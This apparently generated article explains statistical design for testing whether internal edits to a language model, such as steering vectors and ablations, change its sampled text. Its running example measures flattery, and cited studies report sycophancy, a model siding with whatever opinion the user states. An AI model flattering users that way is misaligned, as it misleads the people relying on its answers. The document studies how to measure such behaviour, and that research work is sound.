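# Statistical design for testing whether an internal edit changes a language model's sampled text

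## What is being measured when an edited model is compared with an unedited one?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Researchers often edit a model's internals to learn how it works or to change its behavior. They add something to the numbers it computes while producing a reply, switch off one of its parts, or overwrite some of its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Then they compare the text it writes with and without the edit. Most language models produce text partly by chance, so an unedited model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different replies. A difference between the edited and unedited models' text can also arise by chance. Statistical design means deciding, before the experiment, which quantity to estimate, how to collect the text, and how large a difference would count as evidence that the edit had an effect.

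### How a model turns a prompt into text

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them or more. A formula known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. Temperature changes how strongly the high-scoring tokens dominate without changing the scores themselves.

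The software then draws a token. One simple method is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generate a pseudo-random number in that range, and take the token whose stretch contains the number. In the toy example at temperature 1, the number 0.50 selects the top token and 0.70 selects the runner-up. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. A sample is one complete text drawn this way for one prompt.

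Two unedited runs differ because they use different pseudo-random numbers. Eventually one run draws a token that the other does not, and after that the two runs compute their probabilities from different texts. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes a run repeatable if everything else also matches, which it may not on a shared server. Hydari and Iqbal describe how such servers process several users' requests in one batch, and how the requests in the batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic. This can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, even with random drawing turned off.

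### The common kinds of edit

An edit is any change to a model's weights or to its internal activity while it runs. A steering vector is a small mathematical offset that researchers add to the model's internal representations to adjust its behaviour (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). An ablation sets the activity of one component to zero or to a fixed average value. A clamped feature is a pattern of internal activity, tied to some concept, that researchers hold at a chosen level. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model's replies begin to focus on the bridge. A weight edit rewrites stored parameters. For example, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) used an editing method called MEMIT to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris.

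Steering changes a model's internal activation $h$ at some layer to $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a vector of length one and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the edit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. Steering Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, with a vector for the role of a sceptic lowered its rate of siding with the user by 9.6 percentage points from a baseline near 60%.

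Measuring what an edit does requires making the edit. Researchers often pick a feature because its activity correlates with a behaviour in ordinary text, but that correlation is a poor guide to what happens when they intervene. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared such correlations with the effects of interventions in four pairings of a model with a set of features. Among single-feature ablations that had some effect, a prediction fitted to ordinary text matched the direction of the actual change in only 17–35% of cases. For study design, they conclude that "a specified intervention calls for a specified estimand" (the quantity a study sets out to estimate).

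### The average effect

For a claim such as "this edit reduces flattery", the natural estimand is the average effect. Someone, or a judge model (a language model that does the scoring), gives each sample an outcome score $S$, say 1 if the text flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The average effect is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid x, \text{edited}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid x, \text{unedited}]\,\big].$$

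The inner expectations average over all the texts each version of the model could generate for the prompt $x$. The outer expectation averages over a population of prompts, which the researchers must specify. An edit may well reduce flattery when users show the model their poems but have no effect when they ask about tax law, so the average effect is undefined without a stated population. The definition must also include the temperature and the scoring rule, since changing either can change $\Delta$.

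In a hypothetical experiment, a team uses 200 prompts to test a steering vector that is supposed to reduce flattery. The expected flattery rate is 0.30 in the unedited arm, where the model runs as it is, and 0.24 in the edited arm, where the vector is added. The average effect is −0.06, a drop of six percentage points.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The average effect shows whether the edit changes the average score. Researchers also ask whether the edit changes the distribution of text at all, and whether one particular text would have been different, and the answers to these three questions can differ.

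An edit can change a model's behavior substantially and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose an edit raises the flattery rate from 0.2 to 0.4 on half of the prompts and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 on the other half. The average rate stays at 0.3 even though the model behaves differently on every prompt. Statisticians have long distinguished the hypothesis that the average effect is zero from the much stronger hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on any unit in the experiment. The stronger one is the null hypothesis of Ronald Fisher's randomization test (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*).

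Text can also change in ways that don't affect the score. Kelkar and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt in which the user, writing as John Locke, defended an empiricist theory of knowledge. The unedited model sided with the user, while the steered model politely disagreed. The experiment scored the model's choice between two fixed answers, and that choice was the same both times.

Testing whether the distribution changes at all requires a different kind of test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which deals with changes to the prompt rather than to the model, proposes comparing whole output distributions. Each reply is one draw from many possible ones, so comparing a single reply from before a change with a single reply from after it reveals little. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of measurable text features using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov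 test, which is sensitive to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare free-text replies from the original and altered models. One language model proposes a description of how the replies differ on a group of related prompts. Another then scores fresh replies against the description without knowing which model wrote them. When the alteration was a knowledge edit, meant to change particular facts, about 41 of 135 descriptions held up on one collection of prompts. This method is useful for finding side effects, but it gives weak support for a claim about flattery, because almost any edit shifts some probabilities a little, and a test with enough samples will detect the shift.

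How an edit changed one particular text is a counterfactual question about what the edited model would have written under the same chance events. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two accounts of how the randomness enters can agree on every probability and still give different answers, so the question requires an assumption that no number of samples can establish. A claim that an edit reduces flattery in general does not require this assumption.

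### Why greedy decoding answers a different question

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which removes sampling noise from an experiment. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it as still widely used. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used greedy decoding throughout to test how often two small models drop a correct answer after the user objects. The models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes. Another set of trivia questions would have given different rates, so Aamir and Bin Adil report intervals. These rates describe the one reply that greedy decoding produces for each prompt, and they don't measure how often sampled replies would switch.

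The gap between sampled and greedy scores can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it for true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single token. If the model's chance of scoring 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, the expected score at temperature 1 is 2/3. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0, which raises the expected score to 3/4. In a second example, with chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, removing the sampling noise in this way leaves the mean unchanged but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, making the questions look more different from each other than they are.

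Greedy decoding likewise rounds the chance of flattery to 0 or 1. If an edit lowers that chance from 0.40 to 0.30 on a prompt, the greedy output would show no change, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would make the flattery disappear.

For longer replies, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable reply. It picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a reply that is more probable overall but starts with a slightly less likely word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling token by token reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly.

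Greedy decoding is the right choice if users will receive greedily decoded text. A claim about sampled text requires other ways to reduce the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, lists the usual ones and finds that only two, averaging over many samples and fixing the random seed, leave the expected score unchanged.

### The running example and the basic statistical terms

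Scores in the flattery experiment vary for two reasons. First, some prompts lead to more flattery than others. The variance of the flattery rate across prompts is called the between-prompt variance. Second, the model flatters in some samples and not in others, even on the same prompt. The variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, is called the sampling variance.

| | Unedited arm | Edited arm |
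|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate $p$ | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Sampling variance | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| Sum of the two variances | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.210 | 0.182 |

The last two rows agree because the total variance of a 0-or-1 score depends only on the overall flattery rate $p = \mathbb{E}[p_i]$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model flatters on prompt $i$. The score on that prompt has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages over prompts to a sampling variance of $\mathbb{E}[p_i] - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ equals $p^2$ plus the between-prompt variance, the sampling variance is $p(1-p)$ minus the between-prompt variance. The two variances therefore sum to $p(1-p)$, and for a given flattery rate only the split between them can differ.

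In this example, the edit's effect varies across prompts with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.10, around an average of −0.06. The edit may therefore increase flattery on some prompts.

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value across many repeats of the whole experiment. For scores of 0 and 1, with one sample on each of $n$ prompts, Miller gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the unedited arm that is $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, or about 0.032.

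A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the team observed a flattery rate of 0.30 in the unedited arm, the interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.36. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often intervals built this way contain the true value over repetitions of the study, if all the assumptions behind them hold, whereas any single interval either contains it or does not.

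A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis (usually "no effect") and every other assumption of the analysis are true. Suppose the team draws one sample per prompt in each arm, on the same 200 prompts, and sees a drop of six points. If the edit did nothing on any prompt, the gap between the arms would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.150/200), about 0.039. A gap of six points or more in either direction would occur about 12% of the time, so the p-value is roughly 0.12. This is not the probability that the edit does nothing, because the calculation assumes that it does nothing. This mistake is common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals in every group, including professional statisticians and methodology teachers.

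Power is the probability, before any data come in, that a test will detect an effect of a stated size. Detection usually means a p-value of 0.05 or less, and researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%. Even at that power, two studies of the same real effect can seem to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two independent studies with 80% power each will both detect a real effect only 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases one will detect it and the other will not.

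## What should be scored in the sampled text?

The meaning of the average effect depends on what researchers score. They can record the model's next-token probabilities without sampling any text. They can sample whole replies and score each one for a behavior such as flattery. They can also compare two collections of replies without choosing a behavior in advance.

### Next-token probabilities

Suppose a prompt states a user's opinion and offers two options, A for agreeing and B for disagreeing. The model computes the probability of "A" before sampling begins. For a one-token answer, that probability is the expected score, so researchers who record it avoid sampling variance. But the probability of picking the flattering option may differ from how often the model flatters when it writes at length.

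In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that steering evaluations should use open-ended contexts like those in which people will use the model, consider the model's probabilities as well as its text, allow comparison between behaviors, and include an unedited baseline. Their example for the first requirement used contrastive activation addition, which builds a steering vector from the average difference in activations between examples with and without a behavior. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to itself, then asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone. Given two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change." Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. The example has only one sampled reply in each format, so it only illustrates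 the problem.

A second example shows why they also wanted to score probabilities. A model steered towards short-term thinking wrote that it would wait a year for a better car, as if the steering had failed. But at the deciding word it gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer.

Pres and colleagues then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of prepared replies to 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. On the quarter of replies where the unedited model leaned most strongly the wrong way, a method for increasing truthfulness raised the score of truthful replies and lowered that of untruthful ones, each by 0.08. For a sycophancy vector, both changes were 0.01. The vector for short-term thinking lowered the likelihood of both kinds of reply, including the kind it was supposed to promote. They concluded that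 some interventions work less well than earlier reports suggested. They did not put the earlier multiple-choice results on the same scale, so we can't tell how much smaller the effects were. GPT-4 wrote the prepared replies, and Llama might rarely produce such text itself.

Later work supports the concern about multiple choice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models, using both multiple-choice questions and free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48 but raised the judged sycophancy of free text by 1.11. The refusal vector produced a large multiple-choice gain but no clear change in free text (−0.13, interval −0.54 to 0.18). The two formats use different scales, so only the directions of the changes are comparable.

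One cause may be that a vector can encode the answer letters themselves. In another experiment, Gao, Peng and colleagues built vectors from questions where A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and then reassigned the letters. Under all five new assignments, the vectors pushed more strongly towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning, and under two they pushed away from the meaning. On a different dataset of moral judgments, the vectors pushed more strongly towards the meaning, so the problem is worth checking for but doesn't always occur.

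Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used multiple-choice questions to choose steering strengths on four models, then had a judge model score free text from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved in the intended directions, averaging 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either positive or negative steering.

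Multiple choice may still be adequate for ranking methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that the same method of building vectors did best on most datasets in both formats. Probabilities are a useful cross-check because they involve no judge, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses them this way alongside a main evaluation on judged free text. But the main outcome must be measured on replies if the claim is that an edit reduces flattery in replies.

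### Rules, people and judge models

The easiest way to score a reply is with a fixed rule, such as a search for certain words. Rules give the same answer every time, but they miss behavior that takes an unexpected form. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, counted refusals with a keyword rule that caught only 57.5% of them, mostly missing the softer ones. Flattery has no fixed vocabulary either, so a keyword rule would probably detect it poorly too.

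Human raters can apply a subtler definition, but they cost more. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings of steered text from 190 participants. Automatic quality ratings followed the same trends as the human ones, including the loss of clarity under strong steering. Results like this are one reason researchers often use a judge model, but a judge that tracks a broad trend can still distort a difference of six percentage points.

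Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no scores. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it marks a truly flattering reply as flattering. Specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it marks a non-flattering reply as non-flattering. If the true flattery rate is $p$, the judged rate is

$$p_{\text{judged}} = q_1 p + (1-q_0)(1-p) = (q_1+q_0-1)\,p + (1-q_0).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relationship for a single rate. Subtracting the unedited arm from the edited arm cancels the last term, provided that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both:

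$$\Delta_{\text{judged}} = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the judge in the flattery experiment has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, which gives a multiplier of 0.75. The judged rate is then 0.325 instead of 0.30 in the unedited arm, and 0.280 instead of 0.24 in the edited arm, so the true drop of 6 percentage points shrinks to 4.5. A judge that guesses at random has a multiplier of zero, so the expected difference between the arms is zero whatever the true effect. A more accurate judge shrinks the difference less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, which gives a multiplier of 0.84.

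Researchers can undo the shrinkage by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction with a matching confidence interval. The correction divides the difference between arms by the multiplier, giving −0.045/0.75 = −0.06. This enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the precision lost to the judge's errors.

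### When the judge errs differently in the two arms

Judge error rates that differ between arms can create an apparent effect where none exists, whereas equal error rates can only shrink a real one. Suppose an edit leaves the true flattery rate at 0.30 but makes the model's tone drier, so the judge misses more of the flattery. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.65 in the edited arm, the judged rate falls from 0.325 to 0.265. This false drop of six percentage points is as large as the true effect in the running example, and collecting more samples would make it look more certain.

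*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports errors of this kind in comparisons of two models' accuracy. On a set of mathematics questions, the true gap was 0.3 percentage points, but one judge's raw scores showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Correction can increase the error if researchers estimate the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to both. The correction divides the mismatch by the multiplier, which enlarges it when the judge is poor. On biology questions, where one judge's multiplier was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, a shared correction could give a confident answer with the wrong sign. An edited and an unedited model are usually more alike than two separate models, but an edit that changes the style of the text can cause the same problem.

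Hiding the condition from the judge removes one source of unequal error. The judge should receive the replies in random order, with the same instructions and no sign of which condition produced them. Raj hid both the model and the steering condition and had each reply scored separately. Even then, the judge may still treat edited replies differently if they are drier, longer or more garbled.

The remaining safeguard is to compare the judge's scores with human scores, separately in each arm. Gao, Peng and colleagues scored 918 replies using the median of three judge models. They checked this against human scores on 180 of the replies, which covered every combination of model, behavior and steering strength. Two people scored these without knowing the condition, and a third settled disagreements. The panel's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.927. Raj lists the lack of such a check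 as a limitation.

A high overall correlation can hide a difference in the judge's accuracy between arms, which would bias the estimated effect. Suppose the flattery team labels 200 replies from each arm. About 60 unedited and 48 edited replies will be flattering, and only these can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of flattering replies it detects. If the true sensitivity is 0.85 in both arms, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity would extend about 0.135 either way. A difference that large would shift the judged effect by nearly four percentage points. The team would need to label more replies or make a more modest claim that would still hold with that much judge error.

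### Why standard errors from one judge are too small

The usual standard error measures how much a result would vary if researchers drew new prompts and samples and scored them with the same judge. It leaves out the variation from using another reasonable judge or rewording the judge's instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these extra sources of variation. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

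A confidence interval that ignores variation between judges and instructions becomes more misleading as prompts accumulate, because it narrows around the answer that one judge would give. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, Messing found that nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 matches. On a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated mean, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Instruction wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

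These figures describe average scores and don't carry over directly to a difference between two arms. A judge that is equally lenient towards both arms raises both rates without changing the difference. For an edit, disagreement between judges matters when it is about the difference, and Messing notes that the analysis doesn't capture interactions between the judge and the model under test. The flattery team can check for such disagreement by scoring all 400 replies with several judges and reporting the effect under each. If the drop is six points under one judge and zero under another, the usual standard error of 0.03 or 0.04 badly understates the uncertainty.

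### Testing whether anything changed

Whole-distribution tests look for any difference between the two collections of text, including those a flattery score would miss. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that offer access to a published model are really running that model. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. The same test can compare an edited model with an unedited one.

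The test needs a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns a number for how similar they are. One simple kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If the edit changes nothing, an edited and an unedited reply should be as similar, on average, as two replies from the same arm. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the departure from this:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

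where $y$ and $y'$ are independent unedited replies to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are independent edited replies to it, and the expectations also average over prompts. Suppose two replies from the same arm match at 12 positions on average, and replies from different arms match at 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. With identical distributions its expected value is zero, but an estimate from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance:

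1. Draw several replies per prompt from each arm and compute the discrepancy.
2. Pool the replies to each prompt, shuffle them, and deal them back into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the discrepancy for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.
5. Add one to the count, add one to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

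If 19 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02. The method works because the labels "edited" and "unedited" are arbitrary if the edit changes nothing, so every way of assigning the labels to the replies is equally likely. In simulations by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, a test with the token-matching kernel had a median power of 77.4% for detecting reduced numerical precision and hidden statistical watermarks in the text, with an average of 10 samples per prompt on 25 prompts.

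*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* uses the same shuffling with a different measure of similarity. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It then compares the similarities among original replies with those between original and altered replies. It shuffles replies rather than similarity scores, because scores that share a reply are correlated and shuffling them would give invalid p-values. A rejection indicates a detectable shift in meaning, as measured by the embeddings, but a failure to reject doesn't show that the two distributions are the same.

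The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can detect. Token matching compares replies position by position, so an edit that adds one word at the start of every reply could misalign everything after it and look like a drastic change. Researchers could instead use a kernel that equals 1 when both replies flatter and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy is then the average over prompts of the squared effect on flattery, which is 0.06² + 0.01 = 0.0136 in the running example. Because squaring removes the sign, it still can't show that flattery fell.

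A rejection with a general kernel is even weaker evidence that flattery changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained a model further on computer code and then tested its continuations of Wikipedia passages. The test detected the training more than half the time after one pass through the data, although the passages were unrelated to code.

Tests on probabilities are even more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests on shared servers, so the researchers compared averages with a permutation test. The method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test on sampled text. Such a test is a cheap way to confirm that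 the software applied an edit, such as a steering vector, but it gives no evidence about how the edit affects behavior.

### Broken, empty and cut-off replies

Strong edits often damage the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model and found that side effects such as lost fluency generally grow with the intended effect. Some edited replies repeat one word over and over, some are nearly empty, and some run on until they hit the length limit. In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong steering lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so a limit of 500 tokens would cut off far more edited replies than unedited ones.

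Many researchers drop such replies before computing the score. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excluded replies with a coherence score of 50 or lower. Khan and colleagues filtered out about 24% of outputs at one layer. One of their criteria was very low probability under the unedited model, so an output is more likely to be dropped the further the edit moves it from normal text.

Dropping damaged replies biases the comparison when the edit caused the damage, because the edited and unedited replies then come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose a different steering vector leaves flattery unchanged in every intact reply but produces gibberish on the 40 of 200 prompts that most invite flattery. The unedited model flatters at a rate of 0.60 on those 40 prompts and 0.225 on the other 160, for an overall rate of 0.30.

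| Treatment of the broken replies | Unedited rate | Edited rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them from the edited arm only | 0.30 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| Drop the prompt from both arms | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Keep them and score them as not flattering | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

The first row shows a false effect. The second is correct for the 160 remaining prompts, but it doesn't cover the prompts where flattery is most common. The third is literally true because gibberish contains no flattery, but few readers would take "this edit reduces flattery" to mean that the model stopped making sense.

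Raj used the method in the second row. When a reply hit the first length limit, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096 tokens. If any reply in a matched set of three (negative steering, none, positive steering) still didn't end, Raj dropped the whole set. This removed only 12 of 288 sets, but steering had caused all 12 failures. Seven of them came from the 24 prompts for negative refusal steering on one model, so that condition lost 29% of its prompts.

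Some researchers discard whole steering settings instead of individual replies. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) accepts a steering strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies are at least somewhat fluent. This excludes settings that produce many broken replies, but an accepted setting can still produce a few. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps all 313 prompts in the denominator and counts a reply as harmful only if it is also coherent. This is the better default because both arms are scored on the same prompts.

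Researchers who keep every reply still have to decide how to score the broken ones, and that choice can greatly change the result. In a multiple-choice benchmark that Messing analyzed, one version of the prompt led to many cut-off answers. With that version excluded, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including it and scoring its cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

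For the flattery experiment, a sound rule is to label each reply as flattering, intact but not flattering, or broken. The team should define "broken" before seeing the results, apply that definition to both arms, and report the rate of each label. It should rerun replies that hit the length limit, with a higher limit in both arms. If some replies still have no usable score, the team can compute the effect twice, once counting them all as flattering and once counting none. With 12 such replies among the 200 in the edited arm, the two estimates would differ by six points, as much as the effect being tested.

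## Which sources of noise matter, and how should differences be tested?

After the flattery team scores every reply, it can subtract the unedited arm's average score from the edited arm's. This difference depends on the edit, but also on which prompts the team chose and which replies the model happened to write. The relative sizes of these two sources of noise determine how much extra samples help and which tests give valid p-values.

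### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose the team uses $N$ prompts and draws $K$ samples per prompt in each arm, with independent random numbers throughout. For each prompt, it averages the $K$ scores in each arm and subtracts the unedited average from the edited one. The paired difference for prompt $i$ is

$$d_i = \delta_i + e_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the edit's true effect on the expected score for that prompt, and $e_i$ is the error from seeing only $K$ replies in each arm.

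The average of $K$ independent samples has $1/K$ of the variance of a single sample. When we subtract one independent average from another, their variances add. The error therefore has variance $(\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2)/K$, where $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the sampling variances of the unedited and edited arms. The true effects also vary from prompt to prompt, with a variance of $\omega^2$. The error averages zero on every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with the true effect and the two variances add. Averaging over $N$ independently chosen prompts then divides the total by $N$:

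$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2}{K}\right).$$

Miller derives the equivalent formula for two models answering the same questions, and it also applies to edited and unedited versions of one model.

The between-prompt variance of the flattery rate itself doesn't appear in the formula. A prompt that invites flattery raises the score in both arms, so most of its influence disappears in the subtraction. If the two arms used different prompts, nothing would cancel, and the between-prompt variances of both arms (0.06 and 0.05) would replace $\omega^2$, which is only 0.01 in the running example. The sampling variances are 0.150 and 0.132, which sum to 0.282. With 200 prompts per arm, the standard errors are:

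| Design | Variance before dividing by 200 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each arm, $K=1$ | 0.11 + 0.282 = 0.392 | 0.044 |
| Different prompts in each arm, $K=10$ | 0.11 + 0.028 = 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Same prompts, $K=1$ | 0.01 + 0.282 = 0.292 | 0.038 |
| Same prompts, $K=10$ | 0.01 + 0.028 = 0.038 | 0.014 |

Using the same prompts with and without the edit helps only a little with one sample per prompt ($K=1$), because sampling accounts for 97% of the remaining variance. With ten samples per prompt, using the same prompts nearly halves the standard error. If the team observes a drop of 0.06 on the same prompts, the 95% interval runs from −0.135 to 0.015 with one sample per prompt, and from −0.087 to −0.033 with ten.

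More samples on the same 200 prompts can't reduce the standard error below √(0.01/200), or about 0.007. Going lower requires more prompts. Sharing random numbers between the arms, using a method described in a later section, can further reduce the part of the error that comes from sampling.

The team can compute a standard error without knowing any of these variances by dividing the standard deviation of its 200 paired differences by √200. This is Miller's main recommendation for comparing two models. Miller also recommends reporting the correlation between the two sets of scores, averaging several answers per question, adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups, and calculating in advance whether the study could detect the effect of interest.

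Averaging several samples per prompt reduces noise more when the arms share prompts. For a single model whose chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, Miller calculates that sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More samples can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. In the paired flattery comparison, two samples per prompt cut the variance by 48% and four cut it by 72%, with a limit of 97%.

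### How large the noise is in practice

Miller illustrates these formulas mostly with invented numbers. Wang estimated the components from real results for more than 100,000 pairs of models, calling the variation between samples "prediction noise" and the variation between questions "data noise." Prediction noise was larger in most paired comparisons, so researchers can often gain a lot of precision by drawing more samples on the questions they already have.

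Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaging over samples | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaging over samples | 1–2% | 2–4% |

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and it is about a fifth in the flattery example. With one answer per question, the two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

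The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although total noise stayed about the same. Wang's data all measure whether answers are correct, so the ratios may not hold for flattery.

In open-ended text, the balance also depends on the outcome score. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and drew 100 replies from each model for each wording. Variation between repeated replies accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. Originality was averaged over all the ideas in a reply, which may explain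 part of the gap. The ten prompts made the same basic request, so prompts on different topics could give quite different shares.

The flattery team should therefore measure the components itself in a pilot, with at least two samples per prompt in each arm. The obvious estimate of $\omega^2$ is the variance of the paired differences, but this is too large because it includes sampling noise. The team has to subtract that part:

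$$\hat\omega^2 = s_d^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_U^2 + \hat\sigma_E^2}{K}.$$

$s_d^2$ is the variance of the paired differences, and the hats mark estimates from the data. With ten samples per prompt, $s_d^2$ would be about 0.038, and subtracting 0.028 leaves the true value of 0.01. Without this correction, adding prompts doesn't remove the bias. When Wang omitted it on MATH500, with five samples per question, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

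Averaging also makes very small effects detectable. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough samples, the difference is statistically significant, so researchers need a separate standard for whether an effect is large enough to matter.

### Steering effects vary between prompts

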